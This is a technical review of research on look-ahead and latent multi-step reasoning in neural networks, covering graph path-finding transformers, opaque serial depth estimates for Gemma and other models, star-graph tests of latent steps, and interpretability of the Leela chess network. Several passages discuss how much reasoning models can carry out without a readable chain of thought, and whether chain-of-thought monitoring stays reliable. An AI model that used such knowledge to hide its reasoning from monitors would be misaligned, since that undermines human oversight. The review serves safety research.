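This method would be harder to use on a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", because Lennon isn't in the prompt and the model can't start looking up his spouse until it has identified him. In a graph problem, every node appears in the prompt, so the model has a position where it can work on each one from the start.

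The order of the facts in the prompt can also limit merging. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a three-layer model followed chains of three facts perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 46% with four facts and 25% with five. According to the paper's theory, three layers are enough for four facts only if the facts appear in a suitable order.

### When training fails

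A network may have enough layers for an algorithm and still not learn it. Saparov and colleagues found that whether a model learned to search depended largely on its training graphs. In ordinary random graphs, a model rarely has to look more than one or two steps ahead to find the right branch, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. So they generated graphs in which every look-ahead distance up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer model trained on these was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. A model trained on distances up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing beyond.

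Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, suggest that the mixture of distances helps models build up from short paths to long ones, since models trained on star graphs of a single depth learn far fewer steps. Trees may have helped Brinkmann's model in another way. On a star graph, where several separate chains start at one node, only the first move takes planning, because each later node follows from the one before. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that ordinary next-token training failed on star graphs but began to work on a binary-tree task, where the previous node doesn't determine the next.

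Saparov and colleagues found that even with their carefully balanced graphs, training failed more often as the graphs grew. They trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, and the share that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data fell towards zero at the largest sizes. Making the models bigger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, a model's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to find the solution.

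Writing out the steps didn't solve the problem either. When models could write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up, three layers were enough for every graph size tested. But larger graphs were still harder to learn, and extra parameters again made no difference.

Ye and colleagues offer one explanation for such failures. They trained a two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, and it did almost perfectly on new graphs of the same kind. Yet it nearly always failed on a graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes, although two layers can in theory handle the longest distance in that graph, which is nine. The model had learned to guess that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. They show that training graphs with distances beyond a model's reach encourage this shortcut, because the model can't use the real algorithm to connect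 nodes that far apart. After they removed those graphs from the training data, the model solved the chains.

Saparov and colleagues' models seem to have had enough depth but failed to learn the doubling algorithm. With eight layers, doubling could cover 128 edges, far more than any path in a graph of a few dozen nodes. The kind of graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that models learned to judge connections in grids but struggled with sets of separate chains.

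### Whether this is search

Backward chaining in a tree is clearly look-ahead, since the model uses nodes further along the path to choose its next move. It doesn't count as search, because each node has only one parent and there are no alternatives to compare. Ma and Sojoudi similarly write that trees largely remove the need for genuine search.

The rest of Brinkmann's model comes closer to search. The register tokens hold several partial paths, and the last position selects those that connect to its own. The fallback heuristic compares the children of the current node, but only by whether they are leaves. I would call the register-token mechanism a way of assembling one path and the heuristic a very shallow search.

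Path merging looks more like search. A start node may have several children, and if the model has computed which nodes each child can reach, it can choose the one that leads to the goal. That would be a search that explores all branches at once, without backtracking. The goal comes from the prompt, so this is not evidence of a mesa-optimizer with its own objective.

Saparov and colleagues believe that the model builds sets for every node. This is plausible, since the first layers can hardly distinguish the nodes that will turn out to be on the path, but the evidence is weakest for this claim. The test on 2,000 graphs only required merges along the correct path, so it doesn't establish that the model also explored wrong paths.

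Decoding several candidate paths from a model wouldn't prove that it searches through them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examined models that reason by feeding activations back in as input instead of writing text. Earlier work had found patterns in these models that looked like a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. But similar patterns also appeared in control models that lacked the mechanism thought to produce them. To show that a model searches, researchers would have to change its representation of a wrong branch, for example by making the branch appear to reach the goal, and check whether the model then takes it.

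Researchers have also found planning in recurrent networks that play Sokoban. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) presents evidence of causal plans that the network refines over time, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies channels that represent upcoming moves.

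## How many steps models can take without writing them down

The small path-finding models could follow more edges than they had layers, so the number of layers doesn't directly show how many steps a model can take in one forward pass. Theorists have proved limits for transformers in general, and other researchers have calculated limits for particular models. In tests, models manage far fewer steps than these limits allow.

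### Why a fixed number of layers runs out

Suppose a text lists swaps among five cups, one of which hides a ball. Some questions about the list are easy no matter how long it is. For example, to tell whether most of the swaps involved the first cup, a model can use attention to average over the whole list in a single layer.

Finding the ball is harder because the effect of each swap depends on the earlier ones, but the model can still work on many swaps at once. It can work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2 on all five cups while doing the same for swaps 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. It can then keep combining the results in pairs, much as path merging doubles the distance with each layer. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of layers is fixed, so this method fails once the list is long enough.

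Merrill, Sabharwal and other theorists have studied what transformers can compute without writing out intermediate steps. They compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarizes the results. A circuit can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers, and the circuit's depth either stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions. If a problem needs deeper circuits than that, no such transformer can solve it at every input length without writing out steps.

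Finding the ball probably needs a depth that grows with the length of the list, so the stricter bound rules it out. Planning a sequence of actions with uncertain outcomes probably needs more than logarithmic depth, so both bounds rule it out. These claims rest on conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe but haven't proved.

The theory also doesn't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. A model with 96 layers might handle every list of swaps anyone would write. Chain of thought removes the limit because every written token starts another forward pass, so the number of serial steps can grow with the text.

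### Counting the operations in one forward pass

To get numbers for particular models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token.

They treat the network as a circuit in which each gate performs one simple operation. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller one, or apply a function to a single number. Operations that run in parallel count as one step. Adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps (the base-2 logarithm, rounded up), because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

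An MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output has a depth of 9 steps. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps to multiply the input by a weight and apply ReLU. The second takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps to multiply, add four products and apply ReLU. The output takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps to multiply and add. With eight neurons per hidden layer, the depth would be only 11, so width has little effect.

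Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(f) = minimum, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The size of the circuit C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this condition, a shallow but extremely large lookup table would count as a circuit for any function. For a language model, one marks the tokens as interpretable and takes the greatest depth between consecutive marked points. In an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass at the end of the longest text the model accepts.

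Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that does it automatically. T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Formula | By hand, at the maximum length | By program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
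| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations in the smallest model and 20 in the largest.

All of these figures are upper bounds. If a circuit computes the same function as the model, the depth is at most that circuit's, but a shallower circuit may exist, and finding the shallowest is generally intractable. The program's results are nearly 30% higher than the manual ones because it misses some simplifications. For example, it counts adding a constant to a sum as a separate step, although the constant could be another term in the sum.

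The figures are also counts of elementary operations, and a step of reasoning takes many. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so 4,490 operations come to about 170 per layer. Looking up one fact takes at least one MLP, so the model can do at most 26 lookups in a row, and probably far fewer. The bound doesn't show that the model has learned to use its longest path for anything like reasoning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also applied the program to a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many MLPs for each token. They got a depth of 4,096, far below the 11,268 of Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower in general. The comparison is loose, since the two models also differ in number of layers, and the program evaluated one on texts of 512 tokens and the other at its maximum length.

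### A second way of counting

The result depends heavily on which steps count as interpretable. If the chain of thought became unreadable, the depth would include all the forward passes in sequence instead of just one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which steps count. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, propose a fixed rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*.

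Under their rule, written tokens count as interpretable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, including code and images. They don't count if developers added outputs without that origin, such as raw activations or invented symbols, or changed the model so that it treats its tokens as a different kind of data. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

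A developer can calculate NLS depth before training a model, from its design and the training plan. But ordinary reinforcement learning never changes it, even if the chain of thought turns into gibberish, so a low NLS depth doesn't guarantee that people can read the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to measure how much hidden serial computation a design allows.

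They also let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, with at most 10²⁶ gates in a circuit. One gate can therefore do several simple operations. For example, ReLU(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂) takes three steps in the earlier system but only one in theirs, because the weights w₁ and w₂ are constants. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so a gate can also take four of them as input.

In Gemma 3 1B, 22 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 73. The other four attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of 79. Choosing the output token adds 32 to the total depth.

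22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half of 4,490, although the model is the same. Such numbers are comparable only if researchers count the same way. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers in the residual stream at each position and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

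NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

For Gemma 3 1B, with d = 1,152 and S = 32,768, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling d would add only 4 to the 76 operations per layer, so depth depends mainly on the number of layers.

Depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model 16 times as large is about twice as deep. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth would double every three to four years if training compute kept growing fivefold each year.

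The measure has at least one clear flaw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because a repeated normalization procedure contributes 12,200 operations. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so the procedure can't be doing any hidden reasoning.

Changing a model's design can increase its depth much faster than making it larger. A looped transformer multiplies its depth by the number of loops. If a model fed its activations back as input a thousand times instead of writing tokens, its depth would be a thousand times that of one forward pass.

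Such changes may already have reached commercial models. The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, and some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. This is a guess based on public statements, and it remains unclear why Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor.

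### Measuring latent steps on star graphs

Measuring how many steps a model can take without writing them down requires problems where the number of steps is known and guessing doesn't help. On factual questions, a model can use memorized associations instead of taking the steps. Star graphs avoid this because every graph is new and its nodes are numbered randomly.

Xu and colleagues used graphs with k branches that start at a shared source node and each contain m more nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the source and the last node of one branch. The model must immediately answer with the first node on that branch. All branches look alike, so a model can beat random guessing only by tracing the path between the last node and the source, which they count as m steps. They left out m = 2, where the answer is the node next to the last one.

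Guessing among the source's neighbours is right 1/k of the time, so they converted accuracy to a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A perfect model scores 1 and a guessing one scores 0. With five branches, 60% accuracy gives a skill of 0.5.

The researchers trained each model on graphs of the same depth, with the right answer as the only feedback, and raised the depth until the model failed. A model passed a depth if it did significantly better than chance for at least one number of branches (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10). They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they put a few solved examples in its prompt instead. They also switched off its written reasoning.

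| Model | Method | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Going from a tiny transformer to GPT-4o added only two steps. It helped more with the number of branches. The tiny model failed on graphs with ten branches even at depth three, while the larger models solved them. Graph size doesn't explain the failures, because no fine-tuned model could solve graphs with two branches of six nodes (13 nodes in all), although several solved graphs with ten branches of four nodes (41 in all).

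The figure of seven for GPT-5.4 is less impressive than it seems, because a model only has to do detectably better than guessing to pass. The next table gives GPT-5.4's lowest and highest skill across the different numbers of branches.

| Depth | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 4 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 5 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.70–0.92 |
| 6 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.36–0.76 |

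GPT-5.4 was reliable up to four steps. At six steps and ten branches, its skill was 0.36, meaning it answered 42% of the graphs correctly. But the test was strict and could have missed weak planning at depth eight, because each setting had only 100 graphs and, with two branches, a model needed more than 70 right answers to pass.

The table also shows that the result depends on the prompt. When researchers added examples, the greatest depth that GPT-5.4 passed rose from five to seven. Sheffield and colleagues see this as a general problem with measuring what models can do without chain of thought. Too little help may leave an ability undetected, while extensive fine-tuning may teach the model a new one.

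### What limits the number of steps

Several results suggest that the models had enough layers to carry out the method but failed to learn it. Eight layers are already more than enough for doubling, and giving the tiny transformer 16 or 32 didn't help. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but the best models trained on five steps beat chance on graphs that needed up to eight.

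The course of training also supports this. Models first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gives chance accuracy. Then they either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance, and the tiny transformer memorized its training graphs when it failed. Feedback on the final answer rewards only the complete method, so a model that traces three of six edges correctly still has to guess, and learning to trace the fourth would not improve its accuracy.

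As described in the previous section, a model can extend the method gradually if its training data also contains short paths. Xu and colleagues report that Saparov's team got transformers to reach at least 15 steps this way. Xu's team also taught its own tiny transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed them. The model then solved graphs with two branches and six steps perfectly.

Xu and colleagues found that even after learning the method, fine-tuned models made errors on deeper graphs than they had trained on. Many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. For Qwen 2.5 7B, these made up 95% of the errors. The model had apparently started at the end of the branch and worked back towards the source, but stopped too early. In the tiny transformer, attention also concentrated on the correct branch when the model had learned to solve graphs with three or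 more branches. Xu and colleagues didn't intervene on these activations, so the evidence that models trace the path backwards is only suggestive.

Models that could write out their steps learned to solve 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues conclude that models probably have to write out complex reasoning, which would make monitoring their chain of thought more reliable. This conclusion follows only for methods a model has to discover from final answers alone. Ordinary training data mixes easy and hard problems and may be closer to the gradual kind of training, but GPT-5.4 had plenty of such data and still managed only seven steps. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) also finds that measured depth depends strongly on training.

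### Whether harder problems use more layers

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* provides the main evidence that models with spare layers don't use more of them on harder problems. It mostly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the model school math problems, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. They changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and much less when it was in the second half, although second-half layers mattered just as much for the output. When the researchers skipped second-half layers only at earlier positions, the computation at later positions barely changed. The second half therefore seems mainly to adjust next-token probabilities, without producing results for other layers to build on.

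If so, a chain of dependent steps can use only about half of the layers. The experiment used just ten problems, but its result fits what Biran's team found in two-hop questions, where the answer first became decodable around layer 31 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B.

To compare easy and hard problems, the researchers calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered most, which, as mentioned earlier, didn't rise with the number of hops:

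d = (Σ l · eₗ) / (Σ eₗ)

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l, measured on later positions. If only layers 10 and 20 have an effect, and layer 20's is three times as large, the score is 17.5. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of math problems either. There were only 20 examples at each level, so the test could have missed a small rise. If models combine partial results in parallel, only a small rise would be expected, because twice as many steps may need only one more layer.

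The researchers also asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the researchers suggest that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This is weak evidence, because the larger model could do new computation in the part of its activations that the maps failed to predict.

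*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found somewhat more flexibility with its family stories, which had 2 to 10 hops. In one story, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The researchers tested models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The logit lens could decode family words from about two thirds of the way through every model. In some of the larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

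The researchers then used activation patching to see when information moves between positions. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and restored the original activation at one layer and position. With longer chains, models generally began to process the changed word earlier and used more layers to combine the information. The researchers kept every story in which the change altered the prediction, even if the prediction was wrong, so the results show how information moves but not whether the models reasoned correctly.

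Fine-tuning on the stories made these differences clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models, especially when the models were allowed to lose their general language ability. Models that had to keep it didn't reach plausible answers any sooner on easy stories, though they did start combining information in earlier layers. In the earlier study, small models trained on math from scratch used more layers for later steps of a calculation, but a fine-tuned Llama model still did not on most examples. It is therefore unclear whether a large language model can learn to use more layers on harder problems without losing some of its other abilities.

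## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

Researchers built the path-finding models in the earlier sections to study them, whereas the developers of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, built it to win at chess. In 2024 it was the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's network uses future moves to choose its current one in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

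### The network without its search program

In a normal game, Leela combines its neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that tries out sequences of moves and uses the network's outputs to select which ones to explore further. Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied only the policy network, which takes one board position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. Any look-ahead must therefore happen inside the network's layers.

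The policy network plays well on its own. A bot that used a slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Leela's developers trained the network to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version, so training rewarded it for finding in one pass the moves that a search had found.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. Each of its 64 positions stands for a square of the board instead of a token, so researchers can examine what the network stores at h4, or how strongly g6 attends to h4. Every square can attend to every other, unlike the tokens in a language model, but the ordering rule still holds. Leela relies unusually heavily on attention, with 24 heads in each layer and fairly small MLPs.

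To score a move from a source square s to a target square t, the network uses only the final activations at those two squares:

score(s → t) = S(hₛ) · T(hₜ)

S and T are small MLPs, and the dot means that the network multiplies their outputs number by number and adds up the results. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers similarly store information about each future move on the squares it involves, and all their experiments build on this guess.

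The researchers fine-tuned Leela to use only the current board position, because the original network also takes in earlier positions, which would have complicated the experiments. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

### Selecting the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move.

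Many of these puzzles are easy for anyone who knows the typical patterns. To remove them, the researchers used a much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if the weak network assigned each of the player's moves in the best line at most 10% probability and Leela assigned each of them at least 50%. The weak network also had to assign the opponent's reply at least 50% probability, so that there was one obvious continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

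In one position, White's only winning move is knight to g6, which checks the king on h8. Black has to take the knight with a pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate. A player who looked only two moves ahead would see White lose a knight for nothing.

### Choosing a corrupted board

Activation patching requires a second version of each position. If the two boards differed greatly, nearly all activations would differ too, and patching would reveal little about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted a small change that ruined the best move for a hard-to-notice reason.

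Their program generated a few hundred candidates for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. It measured the effects partly in log odds:

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the original best move. The log odds are 0 when p is 50%, and a fall of 0.2 from there takes p to 45%.

The program kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original move fell below 10% while the weak network's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. It also rejected boards that were clearly better for the player, since a new and obvious move, such as taking an undefended queen, may be the only reason the original move became less likely. From the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least.

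In the knight puzzle, the corrupted board has a piece on h6. White can still play the knight to g6, and Black can still take it, but a rook on h4 no longer reaches the king.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

The researchers patched activations from the corrupted board into a run on the original board, one square and layer at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the best move fell.

In the knight puzzle, patching h6 had the largest effect in the network's early layers, as expected, because the boards differ only on that square. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect, which is also expected because the network scores the knight's move partly from its activation at g6.

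In the middle layers, the network's choice of the knight move came to depend on what it stored at the h4 square, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

The same held on average across the puzzles. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target square. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it compares one square chosen in advance with whichever of 61 others had the largest effect.

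A natural reading of the knight puzzle is that early layers detect the piece on h6, middle layers use this information at h4 to determine that a rook there wouldn't give mate, and later layers move the result to g6, where it lowers the knight's score. Each step would depend on the one before it, as in the two-hop questions.

The patching results support the order of the squares but don't show what the network encodes at h4. It might encode "rook to h4 is mate" or only "the file above h4 is clear". The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers chose the corrupted boards. A change that ruins the best move without affecting the weak network often does so by spoiling a later move, as it does here.

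The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that weakening the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move worse.

### Heads that connect the moves

If the network stores information about the third move on one square and uses it on another, some component must carry it between them. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn, and patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had an unusually large effect.

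A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that lets the first move's target square read from the third move's target square. In the knight puzzle, this weight lets g6 read from h4.

The researchers then set this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The timing is also consistent with look-ahead, since the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

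This is strong causal evidence for a particular connection, but only in a minority of puzzles. In the rest, cutting the connection did less damage, possibly because other heads carry the same information or because the network doesn't need it.

Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the way pieces move. In a knight head, each square attends mainly to squares a knight's move away. They identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers, by manually inspecting attention patterns. They left out kings, which rarely make the first move in these puzzles, and pawns, which capture differently from how they move. Leela seems to handle queen moves mainly with the rook and bishop heads.

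Such heads could help the network work out what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached yet. For example, a rook head can connect h4 with h8 before any rook stands on h4. To test this, the researchers stopped the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move from reading anything at that move's target square, leaving only the connection to the square the piece comes from. This was meant to let the network still represent the move but not its consequences.

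The test used only puzzles whose best line continues after the third move, which excludes the knight puzzle. In 60% of these, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. So the drop came from the specific combination of piece and square, as one would expect if the heads trace the moves the piece could make next.

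This effect is more widespread than that of the single weight in L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger, since it cuts connections in more than twenty heads. These heads probably also have simpler uses, such as tracking which pieces currently attack each other.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The third line of evidence is a probe that finds the third move's target square. Its form imitates the way L12H12 computes its attention weights. Leaving out a constant, the probability it gives to a square y is

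Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

where t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, h is the residual stream at a square, and U and V are learned matrices. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%.

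The filtering made such high accuracy possible by leaving one clear continuation in each puzzle. The comparison with the random network shows that the probe can't easily compute the third move from the board on its own, so Leela must have done much of that computation.

The evidence that Leela uses its representation of the third move comes from patching and from the attention heads, rather than from the probe. In *38.3*, a podcast interview by Filan (2024), Jenner said that removing the probe's direction from the activations often damaged Leela's play, but that other changes could do as much damage. His team also had no experiment in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different move.

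### How widely the results apply

The averages come mostly from puzzles with sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first and second moves land on the same square, which means the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Jenner and colleagues found generally weaker effects in the other 17% of their puzzles. In those puzzles, cutting head L12H12's connection from the third move's square to the first move's square did less harm than cutting the head's other connections.

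Jenner acknowledged in the interview that even some of the selected puzzles showed no effect at all. He and his colleagues could explain many of these cases individually, but he thought readers had reason to remain unconvinced. In his blog post of the same title (2024), he added that the mechanisms seemed far less common in random positions. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, where look-ahead may contribute little.

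The puzzles also include only lines that Leela gets right, because the researchers needed to know which future move to look for. When Leela fails, it could be representing any of many wrong continuations. It may also have found the right one, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how later layers can override a solution reached in the middle layers.

### Look-ahead or memorized patterns

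One reader of Jenner's post argued that the results don't demonstrate look-ahead. Leela might have learned that knight to g6 is often strong when the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. A network that worked this way would need information about h4, so patching h4 would also harm its choice of move.

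This critic takes true look-ahead to be a general procedure that predicts a move, works out the resulting position and evaluates it. Such a procedure can handle combinations of pieces that never appeared in training.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A learned rule might apply only to these exact squares, to their mirror image as well, to every rook mate on the h-file, or to any rook mate on the board. He would place Leela somewhere in the middle. He thought the attention heads, and perhaps the probe, are evidence of mechanisms that many positions share.

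The critic is right that patching a square can't distinguish between these possibilities. But L12H12 is harder to explain as a list of memorized cases, because it connects two squares according to their roles in the line of play, wherever they are on the board. The probe also uses the same two matrices for every square. These results are evidence of look-ahead, but they don't show that Leela steps through future positions the way a chess player does when calculating.

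The critic later tried to test for such calculation with chess problems composed by humans, which are less like the positions in Leela's training. Leela outputs move probabilities and also estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. If it had found a forced mate, its estimated chance of winning should be high.

Leela chose the winning move in slightly more than half of 1,895 problems that had only one. But for the forced mates it solved, its average estimate of winning was only about 40%, compared with 30% for those it failed. The estimate didn't fall as the mates got longer, and Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. A player who calculated every line to the end would solve longer mates less often and give lower estimates for them.

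This is good evidence that Leela doesn't usually calculate these problems to the end. It is weaker evidence about the Lichess puzzles. Jenner thought the composed problems might be too hard, so that Leela often picked the right first move because it looked natural. His team had used the weak network to remove such cases from its own puzzles.

On the team's puzzles, Leela's win estimate depends on the same parts of the network as its choice of move. For the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and head experiments, measuring the estimated chance of winning instead of the move's probability, and got similar results. They had expected this because the two outputs share nearly all of the network. The critic accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, and Jenner thought most of its parameters probably store knowledge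 and patterns.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network to study longer lines and alternative ones. He sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves land. Each new square gets the next number, so the knight puzzle is labeled 112 because its first two moves land on g6 and its third on h4.

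This separated several kinds of puzzle that the earlier averages had combined.

| Type | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate | None |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weakest | None |
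| 111 | Both sides capture on the same square | Not separable from the first move's | L11H10 and L11H13 |

For type 123, the network depends on the third move's square, but Cruz found no single head that matters much. The same was true of two types with five moves, 12233 and 12234. Many heads may share the work, or other parts of the network may do it. Searching only for influential heads would reveal a mechanism for sacrifices but miss whatever handles these puzzles.

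Patching the target square of the fifth move, which is the player's third, affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, and the size of the effect followed the same order as before. The effect was strong if the opponent had just captured a piece the player had moved (11223), moderate if the last three moves landed on different squares (11234), and weak if the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved (11233).

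L12H12 was again involved. It carried information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's in types 11223 and 11234, and to the third move's in types 11223 and 12223. So the head seems to respond to a pattern of captures and moves wherever it occurs in the line. This supports Jenner's view that Leela has some general mechanisms, though types 12334 and 12344 didn't behave as Cruz's rule predicts.

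Other heads have related functions. L12H17 mattered more than L12H12 in some five-move puzzles and was more active when the line didn't end in checkmate, while L12H12 had its strongest effects when the line did end in checkmate. This division would have no obvious purpose in a network with one general procedure for looking ahead, so the result also gives the critic some support.

To study the seventh move, Cruz collected about 2,200 more puzzles with a looser filter. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most puzzle types. In the type for which he reports probe results, the probe found the square only slightly more often than a probe on a random network did, so the evidence for look-ahead to the seventh move is weak. Cruz describes Leela as processing information up to seven moves ahead, but he counts both sides' moves and includes the present one, so the seventh move is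 the player's fourth in ordinary chess terms.

Probes could also predict the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares those moves landed on had no clear direct effect when the player's own moves landed on other squares. Leela may use this information in a way that patching a single square can't detect, or it may not use it to choose the current move.

### Comparing two lines

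None of these experiments shows search, because each examines only a single line of play. Jenner's post describes how a network could look ahead without searching, by examining one promising line and falling back on a move that generally looks safe if that line fails. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but his team's paper didn't test this.

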